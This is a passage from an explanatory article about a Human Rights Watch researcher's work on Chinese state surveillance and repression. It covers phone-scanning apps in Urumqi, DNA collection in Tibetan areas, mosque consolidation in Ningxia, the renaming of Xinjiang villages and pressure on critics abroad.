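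The release also gives an average prison term of 12.5 years, based on 312 known sentences collected by the Xinjiang Victims Database, a non-governmental project, and excluding six life terms. In her Canadian testimony, Wang gave the same figure as the average for behaviour such as praying or keeping Quran recitations on a phone. If she took it from that data, she was too specific, because the average covers all the known terms, not only those for religious behaviour.

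### Phone searches and DNA collection

In the leaked Urumqi police database that The Intercept wrote about in 2021, Human Rights Watch (2023) found a list of about 50,000 photos, videos and sound recordings that police considered "violent and terrorist". Police made residents install an app, Jingwang Weishi, that checked their phones against the list using hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so the app could find a listed file without analyzing what was in it.

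Over nine months in 2017 and 2018 the app carried out nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, in a city of 3.5 million people. It found listed files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. Human Rights Watch used file names and police labels to work out what the roughly 1,000 different files were:

| Content | Share of matched files | Share of flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
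| Violent or gruesome material | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Openly political material | Not given | 6% |
| Could not be identified | 28% | 48% |

Human Rights Watch emphasised that more than half the files were ordinary religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran. But more than three times as many phones contained violent material as contained religious material. Having violent files does not make the owners terrorists, since those on the police list included videos of Mexican drug cartels. The list also included a documentary about the Tiananmen Square massacre and two episodes of a Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria.

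The Urumqi list is very probably genuine, because all but 29 of its files were also in a longer list that The New York Times had extracted from a different police app in 2019. The search results do not show what police then did to the 1,400 owners.

The organisation had also continued its research on DNA collection, this time in Tibetan areas. Human Rights Watch (2022) cited a report from Lhasa that the authorities were systematically taking blood from kindergarten children and other residents. In one township in Qinghai province, they collected DNA from all boys aged five and above. Richardson was the spokesperson for this research, and it is unclear whether Wang worked on it.

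Wang presented a study of Tibetans' phone use in April 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) had gathered more than 60 reported cases of people arrested for phone or internet activity since 2021, according to The Record's *Chinese police ensnaring Tibetans over phone and internet activity*. "For Tibetans, simply using a cellphone has become dangerous," Wang said, adding that posting a humorous video or contacting relatives abroad could lead to arrest. Human Rights Watch said the cases appeared to be linked to mass phone searches and compulsory government apps. The true number of arrests is probably higher, because China does not publish figures for political offences.

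### Mosques and village names

Two later studies examined how the authorities were changing Muslim areas physically and on the map. In November 2023 Human Rights Watch (2023) described "mosque consolidation" in Ningxia and Gansu, which have China's largest Muslim populations after Xinjiang. In a leaked document from April 2018, the Communist Party instructed officials to reduce the number of mosques and demolish more than they built. The government said publicly that it was consolidating mosques to ease the financial burden on poor rural Muslims.

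The researchers compared local government documents with satellite images and videos that Hui Muslims had posted online. In two Ningxia villages, the authorities had removed every dome and minaret from all seven mosques. They had also demolished the main halls of three mosques and wrecked the inside of another's washing hall, which worshippers need before daily prayers.

Human Rights Watch had chosen the two villages because it had information about them, so they may not be typical. Local documents show that the policy extended well beyond them but rarely give numbers. In Zhongwei, which had 852 mosques in 2009, officials reported altering 214 and consolidating 58. Human Rights Watch did not estimate a total. Two academics, Hannah Theaker and David Stroup, estimated that a third of Ningxia's mosques had closed since 2020, which would be about 1,400 of the 4,203 that existed in 2014. Radio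 Free Asia had estimated in 2021 that 400 to 500 faced closure.

The village study is easier to check because it started from public data. Human Rights Watch (2024) and Uyghur Hjelp, a Uyghur aid organisation in Norway, downloaded the names of Xinjiang's villages for 2009 to 2023 from the National Bureau of Statistics. Of 23,291 villages, 3,652 had changed name. The researchers set aside about 1,254 changes from one Chinese name to another, most of them trivial, such as "First Company" becoming "Third Company". They then removed changes that were only different Chinese spellings of the same Uyghur name, using a program that measures how similar two names are. About 1,000 changes remained, and they judged about 350 of these harmless.

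In the remaining 630 or so changes, the authorities replaced a religious, historical or cultural term with a generic one or with Party language. A village named after the *dutar*, a Uyghur stringed instrument, became Red Flag. Of 47 villages with *mazar* (shrine) in their names in 2009, only six kept the word. The last step depended on the researchers' judgement, but the timing supports their interpretation, because about four in five of the changes came between 2017 and 2019, during the mass detentions.

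Uyghur Hjelp also interviewed 11 people from renamed villages. One woman had trouble getting home from a camp because the ticketing system no longer listed her station. Wang told Radio Free Asia that the renaming showed how "dystopian" the government's project in the region was. International IDEA's *Hundreds of Uygur villages renamed in Xinjiang* (2024) noted that the Chinese government has denied allegations of abuse there.

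### Pressure abroad and weaker support

Wang also spoke about transnational repression, a government's efforts to silence critics living abroad, often by threatening their families at home. In 2024 she asked Canada to help universities record harassment by the Chinese government and to review how Canadian agencies responded.

The subject came up again in her NüVoices interview in November 2025, along with US cuts to international aid. NüVoices' written summary quotes her on American politics but not on the cuts. She saw similarities between Donald Trump's style and that of Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and thought that people in China and the United States held similar ideas even though nationalism set them against each other. She said that big American media outlets had often asked to interview her about surveillance because of fears about growing authoritarianism in the United States,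 and that these fears had partly come true.

In February 2026 Wang commented for Human Rights Watch on the China findings in its annual World Report. The Chinese authorities had arrested Tara Zhang Yadi, a student activist based in France, and threats had shut down an independent Chinese film festival in New York. Hong Kong authorities had, for the first time, used the national security law to prosecute a relative of a critic living abroad. Wang said that foreign governments had "largely been unwilling to push back", even against the threat China posed to the international human rights system. The statement did not discuss surveillance technology.

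Seven months later Trump hosted Xi in Washington. Human Rights Watch's *Responding to Xi and Trump's Illiberal World Order* (2026) said tariffs, artificial intelligence and Taiwan might be on the agenda, but human rights almost certainly would not be.
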